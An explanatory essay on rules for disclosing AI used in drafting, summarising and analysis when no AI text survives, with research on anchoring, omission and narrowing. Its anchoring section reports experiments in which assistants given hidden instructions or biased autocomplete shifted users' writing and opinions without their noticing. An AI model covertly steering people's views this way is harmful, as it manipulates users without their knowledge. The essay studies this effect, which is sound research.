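# Disclosure rules for AI used in making a work but absent from the result

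## What is an intermediate work product, and what can a disclosure rule ask about it?

Disclosure rules for artificial intelligence require people who use AI in their work to tell somebody about it. Publishers, courts, game stores and governments have adopted such rules since generative AI came into wide use. Generative AI produces text, images, sound, video or code in response to a prompt, which is the instruction or material a person gives it. The simplest rules concern things an audience will see, such as a synthetic photograph. But a researcher may have a model search the literature, a lawyer may try out an argument on it, or a film-maker may use it to mock up a scene, and the finished article, brief or film may contain nothing the model produced.

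An intermediate work product is anything that people or their tools make on the way to a result, such as a draft, prompt, summary, mock-up or analysis. It need not appear in the result. The final work product is what somebody publishes, files, releases or decides. The same summary can be either, depending on whether it is kept internal or released.

In a hypothetical case, a ministry analyst has a model summarize 200 responses to a public consultation and then draft three policy options. She reads the output and writes her advice paper in her own words, so it contains no AI-written sentences. Eleven respondents raised an objection that the summary left out, and the analyst, short of time, read the summary instead of the responses. Her paper does not mention the objection, and nothing in it shows why.

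Officials already work in roughly this way. The British government has built a tool called Consult that sorts consultation responses into themes, and has used it on a live Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Officials review the themes and the sorting on a dashboard. The government reported that the tool reached an F1 score of 0.76 in its first live evaluation, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the tool's assignments that are right with the share of the right assignments that it finds. The government's press release described this score as good, and perhaps it is, but some responses may still be misfiled, so the quality of the officials' review matters a lot. According to the UK government's *Consult* (2026) page, demand exceeded capacity by July 2026, and a full cross-government rollout is planned for 2027.

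### Label, statement, record, audit

A rule-maker can require four kinds of disclosure about the analyst's use of AI, and each would reveal quite different facts.

A label is a notice on the result itself. The best-known labelling duty is in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Anyone who uses AI to generate or alter text, and publishes it to inform the public on a matter of public interest, must disclose that. The analyst's paper contains no such text, so it needs no label and the public doesn't learn that she used AI. Even if she had pasted in the model's summary word for word, she could have avoided the duty through an exception. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain that the duty doesn't apply once a person with relevant knowledge has examined the substance and somebody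 holds editorial responsibility for the publication. One of their examples is a set of AI-generated public safety warnings that an official approves before they go out.

A statement of how the work was made covers the steps as well as the result. *How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group* (Ntampaka et al., 2026) suggests that researchers state the tool and its version, what they used it for, and which outputs they accepted or rejected. The ministry might write a paragraph naming the model and explaining that it summarised the responses and drafted three options, and that the analyst kept the idea behind one of them and wrote the text herself. Readers would then know that perhaps nobody in the ministry had read every response, and could ask about it, but they would still not know about the eleven objectors.

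Editors disagree about how much such a statement should contain. In *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), a panel discussion among journal editors, Xie wanted an account of the process without an extensive record of prompts, while Hswen thought prompts, versions and dates were essential for judging and reproducing the work. Glickman pointed out that authors who try several models and keep the output they like best can distort their statistics, because the selection is part of the method. The analyst could do something similar by asking for five summaries and working from the one that reads most smoothly, and a statement that mentioned only "a summary" would leave out that selection.

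A record is something the ministry keeps but does not publish. *Disclosure is not documentation* distinguishes a brief statement that someone used AI, usually with the tool and the general purpose, from a structured record of the task, the model, the type of input, the prompt or prompt category, the handling of the output and the human checks. A record that stores who used which system, when, on what input and with what result is an audit trail. In the example, it would hold the 200 responses, the prompts, the summary and the three drafts. Someone would find the omission only by comparing the summary with the responses.

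Complying with labelling law does not create such records. The European Commission notes that Article 50 requires companies that provide generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way, but not to keep a full history of where content came from and how it changed. Record-keeping law comes closer. The US National Archives and Records Administration tells federal agencies that their policies for keeping AI materials must allow proper scrutiny by Congress and other authorised agencies.

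That scrutiny is an audit, in which someone entitled to see the record tests it. An auditor in the ministry would compare the responses with the summary and find the eleven missing objections. MHCLG Digital's *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (2026), a post from the housing ministry's digital team, describes a similar check in English town planning. Five local authorities are trying out a tool called PlanAI on recent and historic local plan consultations. Before the authorities rely on the tool more widely, planning officers review its summaries to see whether they capture what people wrote. These officers may go on to use the tool themselves, whereas an auditor would normally come from outside the team. An audit also depends on the record. If the analyst deleted the summary, an auditor could only run the model again, and it might well write a different one.

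### Triggers and thresholds

Under an output-based rule, the duty to disclose arises only when the final work product contains AI-made material. Article 50 of the EU AI Act works this way almost throughout. The European Commission excludes an AI agent's reasoning steps from marking, and when film, games or advertising producers use AI inside a closed production workflow, only the final output needs a mark. US copyright practice is similar. According to the National Law Review's summary of the Copyright Office's January 2025 report, brainstorming with AI does not harm a human author's claim if she is "referencing, but not incorporating" the output, but an applicant should disclaim AI-made special effects in a film.

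Under a process-based rule, AI use at any stage triggers the duty, whether or not anything from it survives. The strictest version comes from scholarly publishing: *Undeclared AI-assisted academic writing as a form of research misconduct* holds that authors should declare any and all use of AI, precisely enough for readers to separate their original ideas and draft from what the AI modified. The analyst would have to declare. (The term has another use. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, call a label "process-based" when it clarifies how a piece of content was made, as opposed to what harm it might do. Such a label can sit perfectly well under an output-based rule.)

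A small difference in wording can decide whether a disclosure rule covers intermediate work. Valve, which runs the computer-game store Steam, requires developers to fill in a form about generative AI. In January 2026 it narrowed the form to AI content that players consume, leaving out tools that developers use behind the scenes, as PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form* (2026) reported. But in March 2026 Valve's public documentation, *Content Survey*, still had the older wording, which covers any game whose makers "used AI services during development". A studio that generated concept art and then had its artists redraw everything would have to disclose this under the documentation, but probably not under the form.

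Few process-based rules are as strict as the one for authors above. Most have a materiality threshold, which exempts AI use too slight to affect the substance of the work or decision. Resnik and Hosseini, in a 2025 article on research ethics, would make disclosure mandatory when the use is both intentional and substantial. Substantial use means using AI to make decisions that directly affect the results, or to generate or analyse content, data or images. The consultation summary is an analysis of content, so the analyst's use of AI counts as substantial even though she typed every word of the paper.

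A threshold based on text gives a less certain answer. Under the State of Oregon's *User disclosure mechanism* (2026), state employees must disclose significant content creation by AI, such as the translation of a whole document. They need not disclose that AI served as a brainstorming partner before drafting, or that it suggested edits to a mostly human document. For cases in between, the page advises using one's best judgment. The three draft options look like brainstorming. But the same page calls for a disclosure on external-facing content, and its closing test is whether a reasonable person would feel misled on learning later that AI was involved, as the eleven respondents might. An Oregon official in the analyst's position could defend either disclosing or not disclosing, which is a weakness in a threshold.

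Disclosure thresholds for language help have the same problem on a smaller scale. Many medical journals require disclosure when authors use AI to "create, review, revise, or edit", but not when they use it to check grammar and spelling. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, finds these criteria unclear.

Ordinary readers seem to care more about AI use when the AI's text ends up in the finished work. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) gave 727 US residents one imagined writing situation each and asked them, yes or no, whether disclosure was necessary. The situations varied in "directness", the extent to which AI text goes into the work with little editing. At the low end, the writer only uses the AI text as a reference, as the analyst did. Among people answering as readers, high directness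 multiplied the odds of a yes by about 2.6. If the writer could have produced comparable work without AI, the odds roughly halved. By both measures, readers would be less likely to think the analyst needed to disclose. I would not apply that result to government, because the situations involved things like cover letters, tutorials and stories, where the words are most of what the reader gets, whereas the consultation's respondents have an interest in what the analyst knew when she wrote.

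### Addressees and penalties

A rule also specifies who must receive the disclosure. The recipient can be the public, an editor, a court or a co-worker, and the choice alters the effect of the same information. *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence* proposes that authors always give journal editors a full account of their AI use, and give readers one in proportion to the risk that AI influenced the science. Part of the reason is that a mandatory public notice about grammar help adds little and may disadvantage authors who rely on such tools for language support. Oregon's rule also covers disclosure to co-workers, since staff who use an internal chatbot should see a small label on its answers. In the ministry, a colleague who received the model's summary with such a label might have gone back to the responses. A rule could also reasonably require different amounts of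 disclosure to the minister, the respondents and a parliamentary committee.

Who drafts the rule probably matters too, because writers and readers disagree about whether disclosure is necessary. In the study by Fang and colleagues, people answering as writers had about 80 percent lower odds of calling disclosure necessary than people answering as readers.

Penalties also vary. Publishers who ignore the EU's labelling duty risk fines of up to 3 percent of turnover, according to PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label* (2026). Under the strict scholarly position, failing to disclose AI use is research misconduct. Oregon's page names no penalty. Illinois courts do not require lawyers to disclose AI use in pleadings, but the Illinois Supreme Court's *ISC AI Policy Bench Card* (2024) reminds judges that lawyers and self-represented litigants face sanctions for legally or factually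 unfounded filings, however they produced them.

### Is any of this new?

Spell-checkers, research assistants and ghostwriters seldom led to disclosure rules as broad as those for AI. A spell-checker leaves the substance alone. A research assistant can shape it, but a supervisor can ask the assistant what was left out, and authors are expected to thank their assistants. Generative AI can shape the substance with nobody there to question. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* says disclosure matters more for AI agents than for other tools because they can work independently and contribute substantially. The custom of giving credit is also weaker for AI. Fang and colleagues cite earlier work on an "AI ghostwriter effect", in which writers acknowledge help from AI less often than the same help from a human. AI help also takes so little time and effort that an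 analyst with 200 responses and one afternoon will be tempted to use it every time.

Some people argue that using AI in intermediate work raises nothing new. Theis, Goffinet and Jakeway (2025), in *AI Task Force's great work has Illinois Courts on leading edge*, explain why Illinois chose not to require disclosure in pleadings. Spell check and word prediction are AI, modern legal research programs use it, and nobody can always tell AI from non-AI. The task force also considered how an AI first draft of a decision differs from a law clerk's first draft. It concluded that the existing code of judicial conduct applies in full and that judges are responsible for their decisions whatever technology they use.

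In *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary*, Hosseini, Gordijn and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view about journals, though they earlier favoured mandatory disclosure. They argue that researchers never logged their use of dictionaries or thesauruses and will not log their use of AI, and that editors cannot enforce a mandate when they cannot reliably detect AI text.

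I think the reply is right about language polishing, but it doesn't extend to the analyst. Hosseini and colleagues confine their case to revising text that a person has already written, and keep it apart from having AI create new text. The policing problem they raise is greater in her case than in theirs, since no detector could find AI in a paper she wrote by hand, and a process-based rule without a record would depend on her honesty. The comparison with the law clerk is harder to answer, but a judge can ask the clerk which arguments the draft skipped, and the clerk may remember. Holding the analyst responsible establishes who must answer for the missing objection after somebody has noticed it, but does little to help anyone notice. How much that matters depends on how often a summary like this one changes its reader's decision, which researchers can test.

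## Does AI help that leaves no trace in the result still change the decision?

AI help influences a decision to the extent that the person would have decided differently in the same case without it. To measure this for the ministry analyst, we would have to compare her advice paper with the one she would have written after reading all 200 responses, but that paper does not exist.

In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) write Y<sub>i</sub>(a) for the decision on case i when the decision-maker sees algorithmic output a. The influence of AI on a case is then Y<sub>i</sub>(with AI) − Y<sub>i</sub>(without AI), but only one of these decisions is ever made. A stored prompt or summary therefore proves that the AI's output reached the decision-maker, but not that it influenced the decision.

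The number of changes that follow AI help can be much larger than the number it causes. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, sent automated feedback on a random half of the peer reviews at ICLR 2025, a big machine-learning conference. Only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see the feedback. Reviewers revised 26.6 percent of the 18,946 reviews that received it and 9.4 percent of those in the control group. So roughly a third of the revisions that followed AI feedback would probably have happened anyway, and nobody can tell from the log of a single revised review whether it was one of them.

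Agreement with the AI is also weak evidence that it changed the decision. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly varied whether judges saw the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score for defendants awaiting trial. When judges saw the score, their decisions matched its recommendations 70 percent of the time, according to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions. But judges decided much the same way when they had no score, so they would have reached most of those decisions without it.

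The amount of AI text that someone keeps also does not measure how much the AI influenced them. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports that clinicians in one hospital used an AI draft as the template for 58 percent of their replies to patients, and that physicians who used more than a tenth of a draft kept about 86 percent of it. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians elsewhere seldom used such drafts and almost always edited them. A clinician may keep a whole draft that gives the advice they already meant to give, or delete a draft and still get from it the idea of calling the patient in.

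Researchers make up for the missing comparison by assigning AI help at random across people or cases and comparing the groups. This estimates the average influence, in which opposite effects can partly cancel. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, describe a trial in Polk County, Iowa, where the same risk score moved judges towards both more lenient and harsher pretrial conditions, and each of these shifts matters to a defendant.

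AI help that leaves no text behind can still affect a decision through anchoring, omission or narrowing. In anchoring, a person starts from a draft or suggestion and stays too close to it. In omission, she decides without information that the AI's summary left out. In narrowing, she considers fewer options because the AI has already supplied some.

### Anchoring

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The rest had an assistant, built on OpenAI's early model GPT-3, that suggested a continuation whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue for social media in one group and against it in the other. People in both groups were about twice as likely to argue the assistant's side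 as those who wrote alone, a shift of about half a standard deviation in what they wrote. Some of the shift was convenience, since the fastest writers shifted most, but people who took four to six minutes shifted as well.

A later survey asked participants for their own opinion. Of those who had worked with the assistant that favoured social media, 45 percent said social media was good for society, against 35 percent of the control group. Opinions shifted by about a fifth of a standard deviation in each direction, less than half the shift in the writing. Among participants whose views the assistant contradicted, only about 20 percent thought it had affected their argument. A writer who didn't notice the influence could truthfully declare that she used AI but would be wrong about what it did.

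Jakesch and colleagues could not identify the mechanism. They doubt that the assistant simply persuaded people with new arguments, because the writing favored the assistant's view from the first sentence. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation consistent with anchoring: people who write with an inline assistant switch from retrieving ideas from memory to evaluating and elaborating the ones it presents.

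Mor Naaman, who worked on the 2023 experiment, published a larger follow-up with his team in March 2026. More than 2,500 people wrote short essays on questions such as the death penalty and voting by felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Those who saw biased suggestions ended almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale. People who accepted none of the suggested text also moved, and a disclosure rule based on the output would not cover their essays. They were not a random group. In 2023, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so those who accepted none in 2026 probably began further from the AI's position, and the comparison may understate their shift. Naaman told Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* that the team had cautioned people both before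 and after, but their attitudes still shifted. This counts against relying on a notice to the person using the AI, although a notice to readers has a different purpose.

Anchoring on a wrong answer can be much stronger. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for findings in breast images. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent correctly when it was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong.

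Experience seems to matter in writing too. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) found that authors edited AI-generated abstracts less than human ones, by about 63 characters on average, though authors with doctorates edited the AI abstracts more. This is weak evidence of anchoring, since an editor may also leave a draft alone because it is good.

Naaman now writes down his own thoughts before he turns to AI. This gives him something close to the missing comparison for a single case, a record of what he thought without the AI. Writing first doesn't stop the AI from influencing him, though. In a laboratory task in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants first judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own. They changed it in 32.7 percent of trials where the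 AI disagreed and in 0.3 percent where it agreed. People rarely changed their minds unprompted, so nearly all of the changes were due to the AI's influence.

### Omission

Some summaries leave out uncommon points by design. According to *First Impressions* (2026), Amazon generates AI summaries of customer reviews only from themes common to several verified purchases, so a defect that a single buyer reported should not appear. A consultation tool that worked the same way could leave out the analyst's eleven objectors.

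In the preregistered experiment in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people looked at mock search pages on four publicly debated topics. Some pages had no AI summary, and others had one that stressed either benefits or harms. Readers' attitudes, intentions and policy support shifted towards the summary's stance. Selective emphasis is close to omission, but these readers had no professional duty to look further.

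Nielsen and colleagues found no such effect among 206 law students, who worked on legal complaints with or without a one-sentence AI summary. The summaries changed neither the students' speed nor any measure of the quality of their work. AI highlighting of passages in the complaint cut the time by 30 percent with no loss of quality. The students had to find passages in the complaint itself, so the summary could hardly replace reading it, whereas the analyst's summary did replace the reading. A ministry would need a comparison between people who had read every source and people who had read only a summary lacking one known point. Neither experiment made this comparison, but it would be easy to run with old consultation responses.

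### Narrowing

Narrowing is almost impossible to see without comparing many people's work. Doshi and Hauser found in 2024 that people who wrote stories with AI were individually more creative, but their stories were more alike. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a survey of such research, also describes an experiment on visual design. People who used the image generator Midjourney for ideas produced less varied and less original designs than people who used Google Image Search or no aid, and they often imitated elements of the AI images. Psychologists call this design fixation. If a game studio's artists redraw AI concept art by hand, they could carry the fixation into the finished game even if it contains no AI images.

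Research cited in *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) also found that brainstorming with a language model produced less varied ideas than brainstorming without one. But the assistant's design seems to matter a great deal. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) compared an assistant that asks questions with one that makes suggestions. People who answered questions ended with more diverse ideas than they started with, and more diverse ideas than people who received finished ideas in one go. Suggestions constrained ideas in the first experiment, a standard creativity test, but not in the second, where participants invented products.

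All of these experiments used creative tasks. It is a reasonable guess that an official who starts from three AI-drafted options is less likely to think of a fourth, but none of the experiments tested that.

### Tests inside working institutions

When researchers randomise AI help in real decisions, they mostly find smaller effects. At ICLR 2025, AI feedback improved the reviews. Two researchers who compared versions without knowing which was which preferred the revised one 89 percent of the time. But average scores did not differ significantly from the control group's. The conference accepted 32.3 percent of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Thakkar and colleagues had designed the system to avoid influencing verdicts. It commented only after a reviewer had submitted a review, had no access to the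 scores, and was meant to sharpen existing comments without adding new ones. The trial therefore tests whether prompting a reviewer to revise changes the outcome, but it barely tests anchoring, omission or narrowing.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested looser assistance at ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference. One policy banned language models. The other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge the work. A reviewer who relies on an AI summary may miss what it leaves out, and one who breaks the rules by asking for a judgment may anchor on it. Among papers whose authors accepted either policy, the conference randomly moved 1,686 to the ban and left 15,191 under the permissive policy. It accepted 27.0 percent of the papers under the ban and 26.5 percent of those under the permissive policy.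 Their mean scores were 3.31 and 3.32 respectively on a six-point scale, and reviews under the permissive policy were about 7 percent longer.

This result measures the effect of the policies, and many reviewers ignored theirs. In a survey afterwards, 22.5 percent of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model. Among reviewers whom the conference had randomly assigned to a policy, a detector classed 48.2 percent of sampled reviews as human-written under the ban and 35.4 percent under the permissive policy. On the 940 papers with a reviewer from each of these groups, scores differed by 0.002 points (95 percent confidence interval −0.067 to 0.071).

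How much that interval rules out depends on how much the policy changed AI use. If it changed AI use in only 13 percent of reviews, as the detector's figures suggest, dividing the interval by that share allows a shift of up to about half a point in the affected reviews. Reviewers' own reports imply a much larger change, since 91.5 percent of those under the permissive policy said they used a model. Dividing by that figure instead limits the shift to about a tenth of a point. Both calculations assume that the policy mattered only through AI use.

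Lee and colleagues tested anchoring more cleanly, because they controlled what people saw. Admissions officers at a selective US university reviewed 19,545 applications in the 2021–22 cycle, each with a score from 1 to 10 for the applicant's predicted chance of admission. The researchers had built two models of similar accuracy and randomly chose which one's score to show. The models gave different scores to over 70 percent of applicants, yet a more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. Every officer saw some score, so the experiment could not show whether having one at all made a difference.

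Judges have sometimes responded more to risk scores. Lee and colleagues summarise research on Virginia, where higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones. But judges were lenient to young defendants despite their high scores, and used the scores less over time.

The largest trial of generative AI in courts, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), measured how many cases judges decided and, roughly, how well. It cannot show whether a litigant who lost would otherwise have won. The study randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to an AI assistant with training in its use, the same assistant with generic training, or generic training alone. At the median level of exposure to judges with the assistant and the specific training, districts resolved 6.3 percent more cases a year, and appeals fell slightly. AI may also affect parts of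 a ruling that these counts don't measure. In *Invisible judgments* (2026), Dominguez Braswell, a US judge, argues that every ruling rests on "micro-judgments" about framing, anchoring and assumptions, which badly designed AI can bury.

### How far the laboratory findings carry over

Professionals sometimes discount AI that is better than they are. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without, not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so these physicians would have done better if the model had influenced them more.

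They are worse at discounting AI when it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan that compared physicians who saw flawed AI advice with those who saw error-free advice. According to AI-Rx, a medical newsletter, the flawed advice contained deliberate errors in three of six cases, and diagnostic accuracy was 73.3 percent with the flawed advice and 84.9 percent with the error-free advice. All of the physicians had training in AI and were free to ignore the advice.

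These results are compatible with the near-zero averages from working institutions. Laboratory researchers plant errors or strong bias, as Jakesch and colleagues did to explore how far a model could sway people. In ordinary work, the AI often suggests what the professional would have done anyway. A tool could have almost no average effect over a year of decisions but a large effect in the few cases where it is badly wrong. The ICML and ICLR averages can't rule this out.

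How an experiment assigns advice may also affect how people respond to it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) argues that a judge's readiness to follow an algorithm depends partly on the design of the trial. A short trial may therefore be a poor guide to how judges will respond once they use the tool in every case.

The most important factor is probably what the professional can check. In research on a child welfare hotline that Lee and colleagues cite, workers were less likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation when the risk score on the screen was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the family to compare with the score. Access to the evidence doesn't always prevent deference, since the radiologists could see the mammogram and still often deferred to the AI. But an analyst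 who reads only the summary has nothing to check it against, and however expert she is, she can't consider an objection she has never seen.

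## What must researchers disclose about AI used in writing and analysis?

A researcher who reads an AI summary of the literature can miss a study that the summary leaves out. Journals and conferences have written many rules about using AI in research, and several changed them in 2026. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, added a section on AI in January (ICMJE, 2026). Among large publishers, Elsevier updated its policy in June, and Springer Nature had a new framework by August. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors and publishers, set out its position in February 2023. The big machine-learning conferences, including ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, write their own rules.

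Suppose a team studies medication errors in hospitals. A language model suggests the hypothesis that errors cluster around shift changes. It then searches the literature, sorts 3,000 written incident reports by cause, writes the code for the statistics and polishes the English. The researchers check its work and write the article themselves. How much of this they must disclose varies a lot with where they submit.

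### Ideas and hypotheses

ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* recommends that journals ask authors at submission whether they used AI "in the production of submitted work". Using AI to come up with a hypothesis arguably counts, but ICMJE's examples of where to report AI use cover only writing help, data collection, analysis and figures. COPE's statement (2023) covers much the same uses and does not mention using AI to generate ideas.

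Springer Nature has a firmer rule. The *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026) sort AI uses by risk into green (permitted), amber (permitted with human checking and disclosure) and red (not permitted). Generating a hypothesis with AI and presenting it as human-derived is red, so researchers may test an AI-generated hypothesis only if they tell readers where it came from. Using AI to stress-test a research question is green, but authors will find it hard to separate the two uses, because a good stress test often changes the question.

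Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* lets authors use AI to identify research gaps and generate ideas while preparing a manuscript, but they must declare the tool, its purpose and the extent of their oversight. If AI helped design the study, a description of its use belongs in the Methods section, as Zhang explains in *Updated generative AI policies for journals* (2026).

The program chairs of ICLR 2026 set the broadest rule for large language models (LLMs): "Any use of an LLM must be disclosed". They based it on ICLR's code of ethics, which requires authors to acknowledge all contributions to the research. NeurIPS asks for less. Its 2026 guidelines for papers on evaluations and datasets, which follow the main conference's policy, ask authors to document "important, original, or non-standard" uses in their methodology. Asking a chatbot for ideas is probably standard by now, so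 authors might not have to report it to NeurIPS. ICLR seems to want disclosure so that every contribution gets credit, however small, while NeurIPS seems to want it so that readers can judge the method, which doesn't require knowing about trivial uses.

### Literature search and screening

Elsevier requires authors to declare when they use an AI tool to "select, collate, generate or edit references", but not when they use an ordinary reference manager. Springer Nature permits AI for gathering and summarizing literature, and its *AI guidance for researchers, editors and reviewers* calls for authors to declare tool versions, dates of use and prompts. Neither COPE's statement nor ICMJE's section on AI mentions literature searches.

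The silence matters most for systematic reviews, in which researchers screen studies, sometimes thousands of them, against fixed criteria and draw conclusions from those that remain. If a model wrongly rejects a study, the review omits it, and nothing in the text would lead a reader to suspect the error. Elsevier's rule on selecting references probably covers this screening. Because screening is part of a review's method, researchers should also describe it in the Methods section.

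A common standard may eventually settle such cases. *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues, 2026) proposes 18 research tasks under which authors in any field would report AI use. COPE, the International Science Council, the publishers' association STM and the Global Young Academy support the project, and the final version should appear early in 2027, according to SARUA's *Searching for a common global reporting standard for AI disclosure in research* (2026). The draft list includes literature search and literature summarization but has no category for screening. Unless the final definitions cover screening, readers may be unable to tell whether AI was used to find studies or to exclude them.

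### Data analysis and code

The rules for disclosing AI used in analysis are mostly the same. ICMJE, COPE, Elsevier and Springer Nature all ask researchers to describe it in the Methods section. Springer Nature also asks for an "AI Use Declaration" at the end of the paper that refers readers to that section.

Disclosure rules agree less about the steps around the analysis. Springer Nature classes data cleaning and the removal of duplicates as green, meaning uses that do not influence scientific judgement. Weaver and colleagues include data cleaning among their 18 tasks, so authors would report it whenever it had a substantive influence. Their approach looks safer. Two similar incident reports may describe one error reported by two nurses, or two errors on the same ward in one night, so using a model to remove "duplicates" can change the number of errors the team counts.

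Some rules also cover AI advice about analysis. Springer Nature rates using AI to recommend a statistical test or spot patterns in exploratory data as amber, so authors must disclose it even if a human then ran every calculation.

Elsevier requires authors to describe the use of AI to write or edit code in the Methods section, and to report its use to format code for the manuscript in the declaration. Authors may use AI for explanatory diagrams, and one of Elsevier's model captions reads "Initial image generated using [NAME OF TOOL] and subsequently edited by the authors". Elsevier prohibits using AI to create or alter primary research images such as microscopy or patient scans.

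### Drafting, translation and copy-editing

Elsevier exempts basic checks of grammar, spelling and punctuation from disclosure. Authors must disclose AI translation and substantive changes that AI makes to sentence structure or organization. Elsevier also exempts AI features in assistive technology for disabled people, as long as authors use them solely for accessibility.

Springer Nature has moved the other way. Its earlier *AI guidance for our researchers and communities* exempted "AI assisted copy editing" from disclosure. Under its current guidance authors should declare it, though the new framework does not make this entirely clear. The framework lists polishing the language as green and says of green uses only that disclosure "enhances trust and transparency", so a cautious author will declare AI copy editing.

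ICMJE has no explicit exemption from disclosure for spell-checking and grammar correction. Its *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* describes these uses as "generally viewed as acceptable", but this concerns whether authors may use AI, not whether they must disclose it. The same passage advises editors to ask authors about AI use and warns that authors may not answer truthfully.

Even where the bodies agree that authors must disclose, they want the sentence in different places:

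| AI used for | ICMJE | COPE | Elsevier | Springer Nature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | No place named | Not mentioned | Declaration before the references, or Methods if part of the study design | Methods and AI Use Declaration |
| Data analysis | Cover letter and Methods | Materials and Methods | Methods | Methods and AI Use Declaration |
| Writing help | Cover letter and acknowledgments | Materials and Methods | Declaration before the references | AI Use Declaration |

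Weaver and colleagues compare disclosing AI use in a separate statement with describing it inside the article. A separate statement is easy to find and compare across articles, but it removes the information from the research it concerns and may stigmatize AI use. A description inside the article keeps that context, but some uses fit no existing section. An AI-suggested hypothesis, for example, is hard to place because Methods sections rarely explain where a hypothesis came from.

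### Peer review

A reviewer's report is an intermediate step toward an editor's decision. Under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Reviewers*, reviewers must follow the journal's policy or ask permission before using AI, and should disclose the use to the journal. Elsevier wants the disclosure in the comments to the authors, so they learn of it too.

Publishers and conferences disagree mainly over whether reviewers may put a manuscript into an AI tool. Elsevier forbids reviewers to upload any part of it, even to a tool advertised as private. Springer Nature accepts limited use of manuscript content in secure or institutionally approved tools. NeurIPS bans language models for reviewers of its evaluations and datasets papers, while ICML ran the ban and the permissive policy described earlier at the same time.

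ICLR requires reviewers to file an initial self-report written without AI, and it treats a substantial mismatch between this report and the final review as misrepresentation. Chairs may consult the self-report, but authors do not see it. ICLR also asks reviewers who polish their text in a long conversation with a model to share all their prompts. A reviewer could still read an AI summary of the paper before writing the self-report by hand, and comparing the report with the review would not reveal this.

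### The *Stanford Law Review* threshold

Law journals face the same question, though their articles rely more on argument than on data analysis. Stanford Law Review's *AI Policy* sets an unusually clear materiality threshold. It requires authors to disclose generative AI use that has "significantly affected the substance, originality, or reliability of the submission". Authors tell the editors at submission, and the disclosure appears in an author footnote at publication.

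The editors do not expect disclosure of minor copy-editing, broad background research or help in locating sources. They do expect it when AI generated theses, arguments or counterarguments, drafted large sections of the manuscript, or conducted empirical analysis. An author who takes a counterargument from a model and answers it entirely in her own words must therefore disclose using the model, even though no AI text remains in the paper. A rule based on whether AI text appears in the paper would not require this, but it would require disclosure of minor copy-editing that changed a word in every paragraph.

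In the medication study, the threshold would require the team to disclose using AI for the hypothesis and for sorting the reports, but not for the literature search or the polishing. The exemption for locating sources is the threshold's weak point, because a model that finds only the cases favouring one side can change an article's substance more than one that drafts a section. The general test would still require disclosure in that case, but authors apply it using their own judgment, and they cannot assess the effect of sources they never saw.

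Weaver and colleagues say authors should disclose AI use if a reviewer or reader in the discipline would reasonably need to know about it to understand how they did the research or to assess its reliability. This includes decisions that experts normally make but authors delegated to AI, even if a human later checked the result, and many minor uses that add up. The group rejected a numerical threshold because there is no clear way to calculate what proportion of a research outcome AI influenced. SARUA's *New publication guidelines and AI disclosure*, guidance from an association of southern African universities, therefore tells authors that how much of an AI draft survives into the final text is the wrong question.

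### What a reader needs to repeat the analysis

Naming the AI tool is rarely enough to let readers repeat an analysis. The other details they need depend on how the model was used.

When AI wrote the code, readers mainly need the code and the data. Elsevier applies the same standards of validity and reproducibility to code whether or not AI helped write it. That seems right, because a reader can run the script without using the AI.

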